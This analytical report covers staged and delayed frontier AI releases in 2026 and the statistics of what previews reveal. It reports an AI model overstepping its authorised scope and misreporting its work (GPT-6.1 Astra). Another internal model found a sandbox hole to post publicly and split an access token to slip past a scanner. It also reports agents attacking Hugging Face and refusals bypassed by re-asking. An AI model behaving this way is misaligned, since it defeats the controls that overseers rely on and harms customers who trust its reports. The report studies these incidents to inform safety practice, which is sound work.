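| "Over the coming weeks" | All approved Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | Approval and a rough date |

Approval determines which organisations can join a stage, but it doesn't explain why the stage opens in a particular week. OpenAI gave Daybreak users only rough dates.

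### Google's Fairwind programme

Google launched its own trusted-access programme, Fairwind, on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) stated that Google would start with governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms, so that they could strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. Fairwind had more than 650 partners, who could use its first model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, a Google tool that finds and repairs flaws.

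Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner can give access only to its internal security teams and must track how they use the model. It can't share or resell access.

OpenAI is less strict about resale and lets companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build Daybreak models into security products and services for their customers. That makes it harder for OpenAI to know who benefits from the models, but a small hospital is more likely to buy a product from a security company than to pass a background check itself.

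Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs non-customers to its instructions for getting started with Google Cloud. Google probably knows more about existing customers, which helps with vetting. But the arrangement also gives organisations that want the best cyber model a reason to become customers.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected Fairwind partners. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that these defenders and Google's own teams could use a version without the usual cyber restrictions. Google reversed OpenAI's order by giving these defenders the less restricted model before the public had any version.

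According to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon, Deep-Reasoning AI Model For Code And Cybersecurity* (2026), Google said that early testers' feedback would help it refine the safeguards before wider release. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for early access to new models. Inc. Russia lists four things that Google was strengthening in the meantime:

- protection against misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
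- resistance to instructions hidden in outside data
- monitoring of the model's reasoning for signs that it was going beyond its task
- the isolated environments used for testing

Google had a clear list of work to do, but the launch coverage gives no results that would show when the work was finished. Google announced the order of the next stages but no date. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, would come first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

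The restricted stage lasted about two weeks. When Google announced Carbon on 28 October, Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* put Argon's wide release two weeks earlier, which would be around 14 October.

Google reported one benefit of giving Argon to defenders. The security company Wiz was using it to scan public infrastructure for free, and the model found a flaw in hospital software that exposed patients' personal data. Earlier models had missed the flaw, according to Inc. Russia. The case illustrates what defenders can do with early access, but it doesn't show whether Argon's safeguards were ready for wider release.

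### Gemini 4 Carbon

Carbon followed almost the same schedule. On 28 October, Google gave it to a small group of defenders, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised in a post that more Fairwind partners would get access "ahead of wider availability soon" (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*). Google was still testing the safeguards and wanted feedback from the first users (Khaleej Times, *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus*, 2026).

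Thirteen days later, on 10 November, Google opened Carbon to paying developers, businesses and AI Ultra subscribers. The News' *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* describes the prices, plans and usage limits, but not anything Google learned while access was restricted. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* refers to "a sustained period of testing", which is generous for 13 days with outside users, although Google had presumably tested the model internally for longer.

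Google may well have changed Carbon's filters in response to what the defenders told it. To show this, it could have reported how many faults they found, how serious these were and how many it fixed before 10 November. Google DeepMind says it publishes its model evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Neither article about the November opening cites such a report as the reason Carbon was ready for wider use.

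Google said that Carbon built on the same layers of protection as Argon, while Pichai wrote that the company had "strengthened frontier safeguards". Both statements can be true, since Google could have improved each layer. Without results from before and after Argon's two weeks with defenders, outsiders can't tell whether that period contributed to any improvement.

Carbon's benchmark scores gave Google good reason to be careful. Google reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 42.4%. The tests ran without safeguards, so they measure what the model can do rather than what the public can get from it. They also do not show that Carbon would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, because OpenAI relied on experts' attacks on well-defended systems as well. Still, the scores make it hard to argue that Carbon needed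 much less testing than Astra.

### Safety steps, price steps and speed

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limited stage | 3 September | 30 September | 28 October |
| Wider paid access | Within ten days | After about two weeks | After 13 days |
| Safety steps | Stronger safeguards before launch, advanced cyber tasks blocked for most users | Stronger safeguards and feedback from defenders | More safeguard testing and feedback from defenders |
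| API price per million input and output tokens | $10 and $50 | $2 and $10, rising to $4 and $20 | $2 and $10, rising to $4 and $20 |
| Date of price change | None announced at launch | 1 December | 1 December |

Google's first stages were only days longer than OpenAI's. That difference is a poor measure of caution, because OpenAI had already publicly delayed Astra for several weeks, and Google's schedule does not show how long it tested Argon and Carbon before announcing them. Google went from Argon's first outside users to the wide sale of Carbon in 41 days. Argon had been on wide sale for only about two weeks when defenders got its successor, Carbon, so Google had little time to learn from ordinary customers before starting the next release.

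The price steps are easier to verify than the safety steps. Google's AI Ultra subscription starts at $99.99 a month. As with GPT-4.5, the subscription price limits demand on the servers but does little to prevent misuse, because a criminal can pay per query through the API instead. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $20 on Astra. On Carbon it costs $4 at the introductory price and $8 from 1 December.

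Google's discount ended on 30 November, so customers who bought access to Carbon on the first day had three weeks at the lower price. If Google had limited the model to defenders for another three weeks, it would have had to extend the offer or launch at double the price. Extending the offer would have been easy, but the people responsible for safety would then have had to ask for a change to the sales plan as well as more time.

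## GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model: a cancelled release and a postponed training run

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Customers had no early or reduced version of either model to try, so neither case was a staged release.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted the model to be better at reporting to users what work it had done.

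These two faults are worse together. Suppose a customer asks the model to repair one program on a server. A model that exceeds its scope might also change another program's security settings. If it then leaves that change out of its report, the customer has no reason to check those settings.

A limited preview would have been a poor way to handle a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. Vetting keeps out people who want to misuse a model, but it doesn't make the model any safer for honest customers. A preview would have put fewer customers at risk than a full release, but it relies on early users to notice faults, which is harder when the model misreports its work. OpenAI had already found the problem, so it had little to gain from a preview that might reveal it.

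Internal tests clearly affected the outcome here, while their effect on most of the stages in earlier sections is less clear. But OpenAI said only that the model was not as good as the company wanted. It gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the Journal's report. Customers therefore got an Astra update 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1.

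OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 instead of releasing it late, which makes this a cancellation by the first section's definitions. The distinction matters less to customers if GPT-6.2 is essentially GPT-6.1 with more training, because they then got a repaired version of the same model a few weeks late under a new number.

The more important question is whether OpenAI had fixed the faults. Bloomberg reports OpenAI's claims that the new model was more efficient at difficult tasks and beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI also said that the model followed users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. This is only loosely related to staying within scope, because a model can format a spreadsheet exactly as asked and still open files it had no permission to read.

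Results for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would be better evidence. Bloomberg's report of the launch does not include this comparison. OpenAI had published a similar comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's good results did not guarantee that later versions would stay within scope. Customers therefore needed new results for GPT-6.2.

OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The restriction makes training safer because a model that acts outside its limits has fewer ways to reach other people's computers. It does little to protect a customer who gives the finished model access to the internet or to company files.

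### Four holds in Amodei's essay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on slowing down AI development. It combines ideas for a federal law with a list of steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. The company had held back its own models in four ways.

| What Anthropic held back | Does the model exist? | Reason given | What ends the hold | Kind of decision |
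|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | No | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, in January at the earliest | Postponed training |
| General release of new frontier models | Presumably | Misuse classifiers not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers | Delayed release |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Yes | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Anthropic's own judgement | Staging of internal use |
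| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Yes | Slowing the use of AI to improve AI | 14 days after training | Staging of internal use |

Pretraining is the first and largest part of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend.

The release pause is a real delay, and ending it depends on evidence about safeguards, since Anthropic said that its classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The company did not name the models or give a date. Three weeks earlier, it had released Fable 5.2 with filters that blocked fewer requests than before. The two decisions are compatible if the pause applies only to stronger models, but customers had no published standard to check either decision against.

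### How the headlines turned training into release

Some journalists reported the training delay accurately. Lotz (2026) used the word "delay" in the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and WPXI used "delays" in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Other reports confused the postponed training run with the release pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) opens by saying that the company was slowing the release, then cites the later start of training as evidence. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release and limiting its use by employees, and that this gave researchers six more weeks. This account combines three separate holds into one. The six-week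 delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, so employees could not have been using it.

A headline about a paused release wasn't necessarily wrong, because Anthropic had paused releases too. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, for example, led with the postponed launches and then reported the training delay. Constantin (2026) distinguishes between the decisions in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, but someone who sees only the title might expect the model to be available in January, when Anthropic planned to start training it.

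The difference affects what several groups of people should do:

- **Customers** who believe that a finished model is weeks away may put off a purchase, although its training has not even begun.
- **Rivals** gain more time to catch up if Anthropic trains its next model later. If Anthropic only withholds a finished model from customers, its own researchers may still be able to use that model to build the next one.
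- **Regulators** can ask to test a finished model, and have reason to worry about theft or misbehaviour inside the company. Before training starts, they can inspect only the plans and the security of the computers.

### What Anthropic planned to do with six weeks

Anthropic wanted its next model to be better aligned and the model's weights to be harder to steal. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company set up restricted computing environments, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data.

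It makes sense to do this work before training because thieves can copy weights as soon as they exist, so security added just before release may come too late. Problems in the training data are also easier to correct before a model has learned from them.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its model-building teams to alignment, security and related work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves are better evidence of effort than the dates alone, because people who are securing the company's systems can't spend the same hours making models more capable. Anthropic also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is hard to interpret without a breakdown by severity, since one flaw that exposes the weights matters more than thousands of trivial ones.

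Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, partly supports him. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without progress would mean losing as much improvement as 12 weeks would have the year before. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so its progress did not stop completely.

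Although the new start date is for training, it has both kinds of release condition from the first section. January is a milestone, and Anthropic can wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei did not say how Anthropic would measure whether that progress was sufficient, so a January start would show only that Anthropic was satisfied.

### The 14-day wait as staging of internal use

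Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If each model shortens the time to the next, progress could speed up until people can no longer supervise it properly. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but might be able to soon. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said shortly before the essay that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

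Anthropic's experimental rule works in two steps:

1. Once Anthropic approves a model for internal use, staff may use it for alignment, security and other safety work.
2. Fourteen days after training ends, staff may also use it for research that aims to make future models more capable.

This resembles a staged release in that one group gets the model before another and may find a fault in time to change what happens next. The difference is that all the users work for the developer.

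The second step depends on a fixed number of days, so it is a milestone condition. The 14 days begin when training ends, so the internal review uses up some of them. Safety staff get a head start of nearly two weeks if the review takes one day, as it did for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but only two days if it takes 12.

The rule probably slows research only a little. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. If the company finished training new frontier models at similar intervals, the rule would keep the newest one out of capabilities research between a sixth and a fifth of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model during those weeks.

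Amodei wants a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. With a 90-day wait and those intervals, each new model would have a successor before capabilities researchers could use it. The comparison is rough, because his proposal covers only models much more capable than the last, which may appear less often. He argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

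The two kinds of research are also hard to separate. A better way of training a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful to customers, so it could count as alignment or capabilities work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic decides how to classify such work.

### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, raising a record $81 billion. The shares had fallen below that price the week before the essay. On 30 November, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% on the day.

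The delay was not entirely news to investors, so they were not necessarily rewarding Anthropic for its caution. Tech Trenches reports that the company's listing documents of 26 October had already disclosed a decision to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The documents described this decision among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors. Investors who had read them knew about the delay when they bought their shares.

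Anthropic's shares may also have risen because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, and other traders could buy earlier in the day in anticipation. Investors may also have liked other parts of the essay. The rise therefore shows at most that the announcement did not worry investors enough to outweigh everything else.

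### Safety advocates' criticism and Amodei's reply

Anthropic was already under pressure from former supporters. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest.

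The 14-day wait addresses the protesters' concern without meeting their demand, since it allows the practice after two weeks.

In late November, rumours also spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown or mistaken. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. The rumours are a weak reason to doubt him, because the company had disclosed the delay a month before they spread.

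Critics of the essay concentrated on enforcement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed several of its proposals but doubted that tests and audits would be effective unless a bad result had consequences. He also found that the essay didn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely. Six more weeks of careful engineering won't help if careful engineering can't control such a system.

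Amodei answers that Anthropic can do more good by competing than by stopping. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has large benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He argues that Anthropic pushes other companies to adopt careful practices by showing that they can succeed commercially, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". He promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

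This argument also limits how long Anthropic is likely to wait. Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A long delay would shrink the lead that he thinks gives Anthropic influence. thezvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that this works to some extent, so the two disagree mainly about how much influence Anthropic would lose.

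### What delay and staging can each do

A delay can prevent harm that happens before anyone outside the company is supposed to have the model. For example, admitting customers in stages would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July. Postponing training goes further than postponing release, because before training there are no weights to steal and no model to misbehave. It can also slow the growth of capabilities while safety work continues. Amodei (2026) made this his main argument in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that risk prevention needed time to keep up.

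Delay is worse than staged release at revealing problems the developer has not thought to test for. Internal tests caught GPT-6.1's faults because OpenAI was looking for that kind of behaviour. Staged release also lets some people benefit from the model while others wait. During a delay, security teams that could have used the model to repair software have to wait along with attackers.

Claude Mythos Preview went through both a delay and a staged release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying it had held Mythos back for four months. For the first six weeks, only Anthropic's staff could use the model, so everyone else faced a delay. For the next nine weeks, until Fable 5 came out, the public was still waiting, but Project Glasswing's partners were finding and reporting flaws. It is fair to say the public waited all 15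 weeks, but describing the whole period as holding the model back leaves out the partners' work, which made the last nine weeks more useful.

Staging is also easier for outsiders to confirm than a delay. Project Glasswing's partners could say whether they had the model, and ordinary customers could see that they did not. Measuring a delay requires knowing both the original date and the actual one. Anthropic published its November date only after abandoning it, and outsiders can't see a training run begin. Anthropic also gave only months, so the move from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from under five to 13 weeks.

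The listing documents offer some corroboration, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, but notes that only the company knows the dates. OpenAI's planned October release likewise became widely known through reports of its cancellation, although anyone could see when GPT-6.2 came out.

Outside evaluators could check a training delay more directly. Johnson says that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have staff working inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. thezvi says that evaluators at AI companies get less access than this, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A planned training date is one such secret, since rivals could use it to time their own releases. But Anthropic could tell the evaluators the date in confidence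 and let them confirm later whether training had started early, on time or late.

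## What a limited first stage can reveal and protect

Developers argue that a limited first stage lets them learn from use and gives defenders a head start on attackers. The size of both benefits depends on who the first users are, how many sessions they run and how long they have access before others do.

### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to release less powerful versions of its technology to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a company would do better to learn from each release than to plan without that experience. It also argued that gradual progress would give governments and institutions time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low. OpenAI said it would change course significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for example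 because its models empowered malicious actors.

OpenAI's post *How we think about safety and alignment* repeats the argument and contrasts it with the company's caution over GPT-2, which it attributes to an older belief that AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune reports that he also thought the post biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His criticism of the history is fair, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps and studied its use along the way.

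OpenAI mainly argues for releasing a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. A company could do that and still give every model to everyone on its first day. The argument supports a limited first stage only if a small group's use reveals something that testing missed.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, and monitored it. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the task's instructions said to post them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox prevented this, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key, so the model split the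 token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running.

OpenAI paused access, turned these incidents into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

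This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, although it comes from OpenAI and all the users were its own staff. A company also has to apply what it learns everywhere it runs its models. OpenAI later said the safeguards it used in production in July would have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests those agents were running without them.

### What a preview without incidents can prove

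If a preview produces no incidents, the true incident rate may still be above zero. Suppose each session has the same independent probability $p$ of an incident. The probability of seeing none in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

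Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ sessions without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about $3/n$.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, though the number of partners and the length of the preview resemble those of GPT-5.6. If 20 partners each run 1,000 sessions a day for 13 days, they run 260,000 sessions in total. If none of these produces an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 1.2 in 100,000. If the public then runs 1.2 billion sessions a week, an incident rate at that upper bound would produce roughly 14,000 incidents a week.

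The preview can't rule out an incident rate as high as the bound, but the true rate may be much lower. A longer preview would hardly help. To bring the bound down to one incident a week, the 20 partners would have to run 3.6 billion sessions without an incident, which would take about 490 years.

A preview is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. In this example, a fault that affects one session in 1,000 would appear about 260 times. If a fault affected one session in a million, the partners would have a 23% chance of seeing it at least once, while the public would encounter it about 1,200 times a week.

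The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles. Sessions at the same company tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them may reveal little more than a hundred would. In the extreme case where each partner counts as a single observation, 20 partners without an incident are still compatible with a fault that affects 14% of organisations.

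*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small sample. The method estimates how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, so researchers can forecast the worst cases in a larger one. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. From 260,000 sessions, that would cover 260 million, or about a day and a half of public use in the example. The forecast still depends on the kinds of request in the sample, so it can't account for users who are missing from the preview altogether.

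### Vetted partners and targeted tests

When a developer has vetted its first partners, as with GPT-5.6, an absence of misuse during the preview mostly confirms that the vetting worked. Suppose that attackers run one in every 10,000 public sessions and succeed in 5% of the sessions they run. At 1.2 billion public sessions a week, there would be 6,000 successful attacks a week, but a preview with no attackers would show none however long it lasted.

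Partners also use the model differently from ordinary users. A bank's security team sends it a lot of code but probably has few long personal conversations with it, so the team won't discover how the model treats a distressed teenager.

Targeted tests make up for some of this by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack nearby systems 56% of the time in OpenAI's tests for that behavior. At that rate, four tests would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. If such a situation came up in one of every 100,000 normal sessions, the 20 partners would encounter it two or three times in 13 days and would have a 23% chance of seeing no attack.

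The rule of three also applies to GPT-6 Astra's clean record in these tests, since a model that passes all 100 tests could still fail up to 3% of the time. OpenAI warns that the percentages describe performance under test conditions, where the cyber safeguards were inactive, rather than in normal use.

Targeted tests only cover situations that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI wrote its test only after its agents had attacked a real company. Limited use and targeted tests therefore work best together, because a user can find a fault once and the developer can then reproduce it hundreds of times. To test for misuse, the developer needs people who will play the attacker. They can do this before the first stage opens, so testing for misuse is a weak reason for a preview.

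### If each model is only a small advance

A preview may not teach a developer enough to justify the wait. If a new model is only slightly better than models already on sale, it adds little danger, and there is little need to introduce it gradually. A developer that tests its models thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, builds strong filters and monitors use would probably catch most problems anyway. This objection was quite convincing before 2026, although no developer did all of those things well.

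Defenders of staging reply that a model that is no more capable overall may still have a new weakness that wider testing would find. They also argue that the size of the advance matters less with open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake later. Staging can also limit functions instead of users. A developer could launch without fine-tuning or advanced scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The limit on scaffolding is hard to enforce because customers often build their own, but monitoring and caps on requests can prevent some of this. The developer can also keep its own best scaffolding private at first.

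The objection doesn't apply once a fairly small advance can enable catastrophic misuse, and the 2026 advances in cybersecurity were not small. AISI tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

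The size of the jump was a good reason to start with a few users for Mythos Preview. The objection still applies to GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI considered roughly level with a model already on sale. Developers should decide case by case, and should not rely on a model's name to judge whether a jump has happened. As AISI pointed out after testing the newer version of Mythos Preview, large gains do not always come with a new release.

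### How long defenders stay ahead

The defenders' lead begins when they get the model and ends when attackers can use one that is just as good. That happens at general release or when an equal model appears elsewhere, whichever comes first:

$$L = \min(t_{\text{general}},\; t_{\text{equal}}) - t_{\text{first}}$$

The developer controls only the date of general release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how the developer should set that date. In the model, a defender has to detect a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side attempts one step per round, and a better AI model makes that step more likely to succeed.

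The table uses invented numbers to show why the order of access matters. Suppose each step succeeds 40% of the time with the old AI model and 80% with the new one, and shipping a finished patch always takes one round. The table leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

| Who has the new model | Average rounds to build an exploit | Average rounds to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 8.5 |
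| Both sides | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Defenders only | 5 | 4.75 |

Giving the model to both sides makes both faster, but the attacker still finishes first. A delayed release leaves both sides with the old model, so the attacker finishes first again. The defender finishes first only with early access, though users still have to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues reach the same conclusion using real vulnerability data and estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models. They find that early access for defenders is also best for the developer, even though postponing the public release costs the developer money.

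Their result depends on attackers staying one generation behind, and a single developer can't guarantee that. Project Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview by 7 April, and many had already been using it for several weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

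By this measure, the lead lasted at most 23 days from the launch of Glasswing. But Mythos Preview scored 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7 on a test of exploit writing cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The public version of GPT-5.5 also had filters that blocked high-risk cyber requests. By the end of April, the lead had largely gone over attackers who could get past those filters, but it lasted longer over everyone else.

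Open-weight models better indicate when attackers can work without filters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with older hosted models in July 2026. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as hosted models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released 5 months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 was nearly 7 months behind. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

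Safeguards did little to restrict these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. V4-Pro was also much cheaper to use than the other models. One attempt at a simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could try about 70 times with V4-Pro, although each attempt would be less likely to succeed than one with Opus 4.6.

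If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the open models had caught up only with models from before the April jump. Later results support that caution. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

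### Whether the lead is long enough to patch

A head start protects people only if defenders can find flaws, fix them and install the patches before it ends. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found through Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average. Installing the patches usually takes longer. SecurityWeek, citing Verizon's annual data breach report, puts the median time for organisations to patch fully at 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before.

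The two figures add up to about 57 days from finding a flaw to repairing it at a typical organisation. This is a rough estimate, because one figure is an average, the other is a median, and they describe different flaws. It can still indicate how late in the lead a partner could find a flaw and expect half of organisations to install the patch before the lead ends.

| What ends Mythos Preview's lead | Days after 7 April | Latest day to find a flaw |
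|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, by the date of AISI's report | 23 | None |
| General release of Fable 5 | 63 | Day 6 |
| An equal open-weight model after 4 months | 122 | Day 65 |
| An equal open-weight model after 7 months | 214 | Day 157 |

The partners who started several weeks before the launch had more time than this. Filters on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 also kept many attackers from using those models fully after the first two dates. But if a maintainer takes the full 90 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows, and organisations then take another 43 to install the patch, the total is 133 days, which is too long even for the 4-month case.

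Some software gets repaired much faster, especially browsers and online services that update automatically. Elsewhere, organisations are slow to patch even flaws they know attackers are using. According to SecurityWeek, they patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, down from 38% in 2024. The median organisation had about 50% more of them to patch. These figures cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the backlog was growing before Mythos Preview existed. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that some programmes that collect reports of flaws, including curl's, have already had to close because they received too many.

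Early access to a better flaw-finding model mainly speeds up the first part of this process. A lead can also end early if an attacker takes over a partner's account. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks under different forms of access. It finds that access for trusted customers could be safe enough for the most advanced models of June 2026, but only if independent auditors confirm that measures such as identity checks, monitoring and protection against stolen accounts work well enough. The estimate relies on assumed scenarios because the measurements it needs do not yet exist.

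### What Glasswing achieved, by the numbers

Mosk's November 2026 working paper is the only study so far that measures what a limited stage of this kind achieved. He compares 13 companies that had Mythos Preview (the 11 launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He checks how the number of publicly disclosed flaws in each group's products changed between October 2025 and September 2026.

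Disclosures by companies with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or roughly 36 more flaws per company each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Companies' own security teams found about 4 of the disclosed flaws per month before access and 32 afterwards, which is the best sign that the model was responsible. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

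Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison because they are mostly smaller and face stricter disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%. The two results are more consistent than they look, because the comparison with the large companies had to stop in May, before Anthropic widened the programme, and the increase relative to Chinese companies was also fairly small in the first two months.

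The share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Glasswing reduced attacks. If a company discloses 2.2 times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls by 55%. The result is still reassuring, because disclosing more flaws could have given attackers more to work with.

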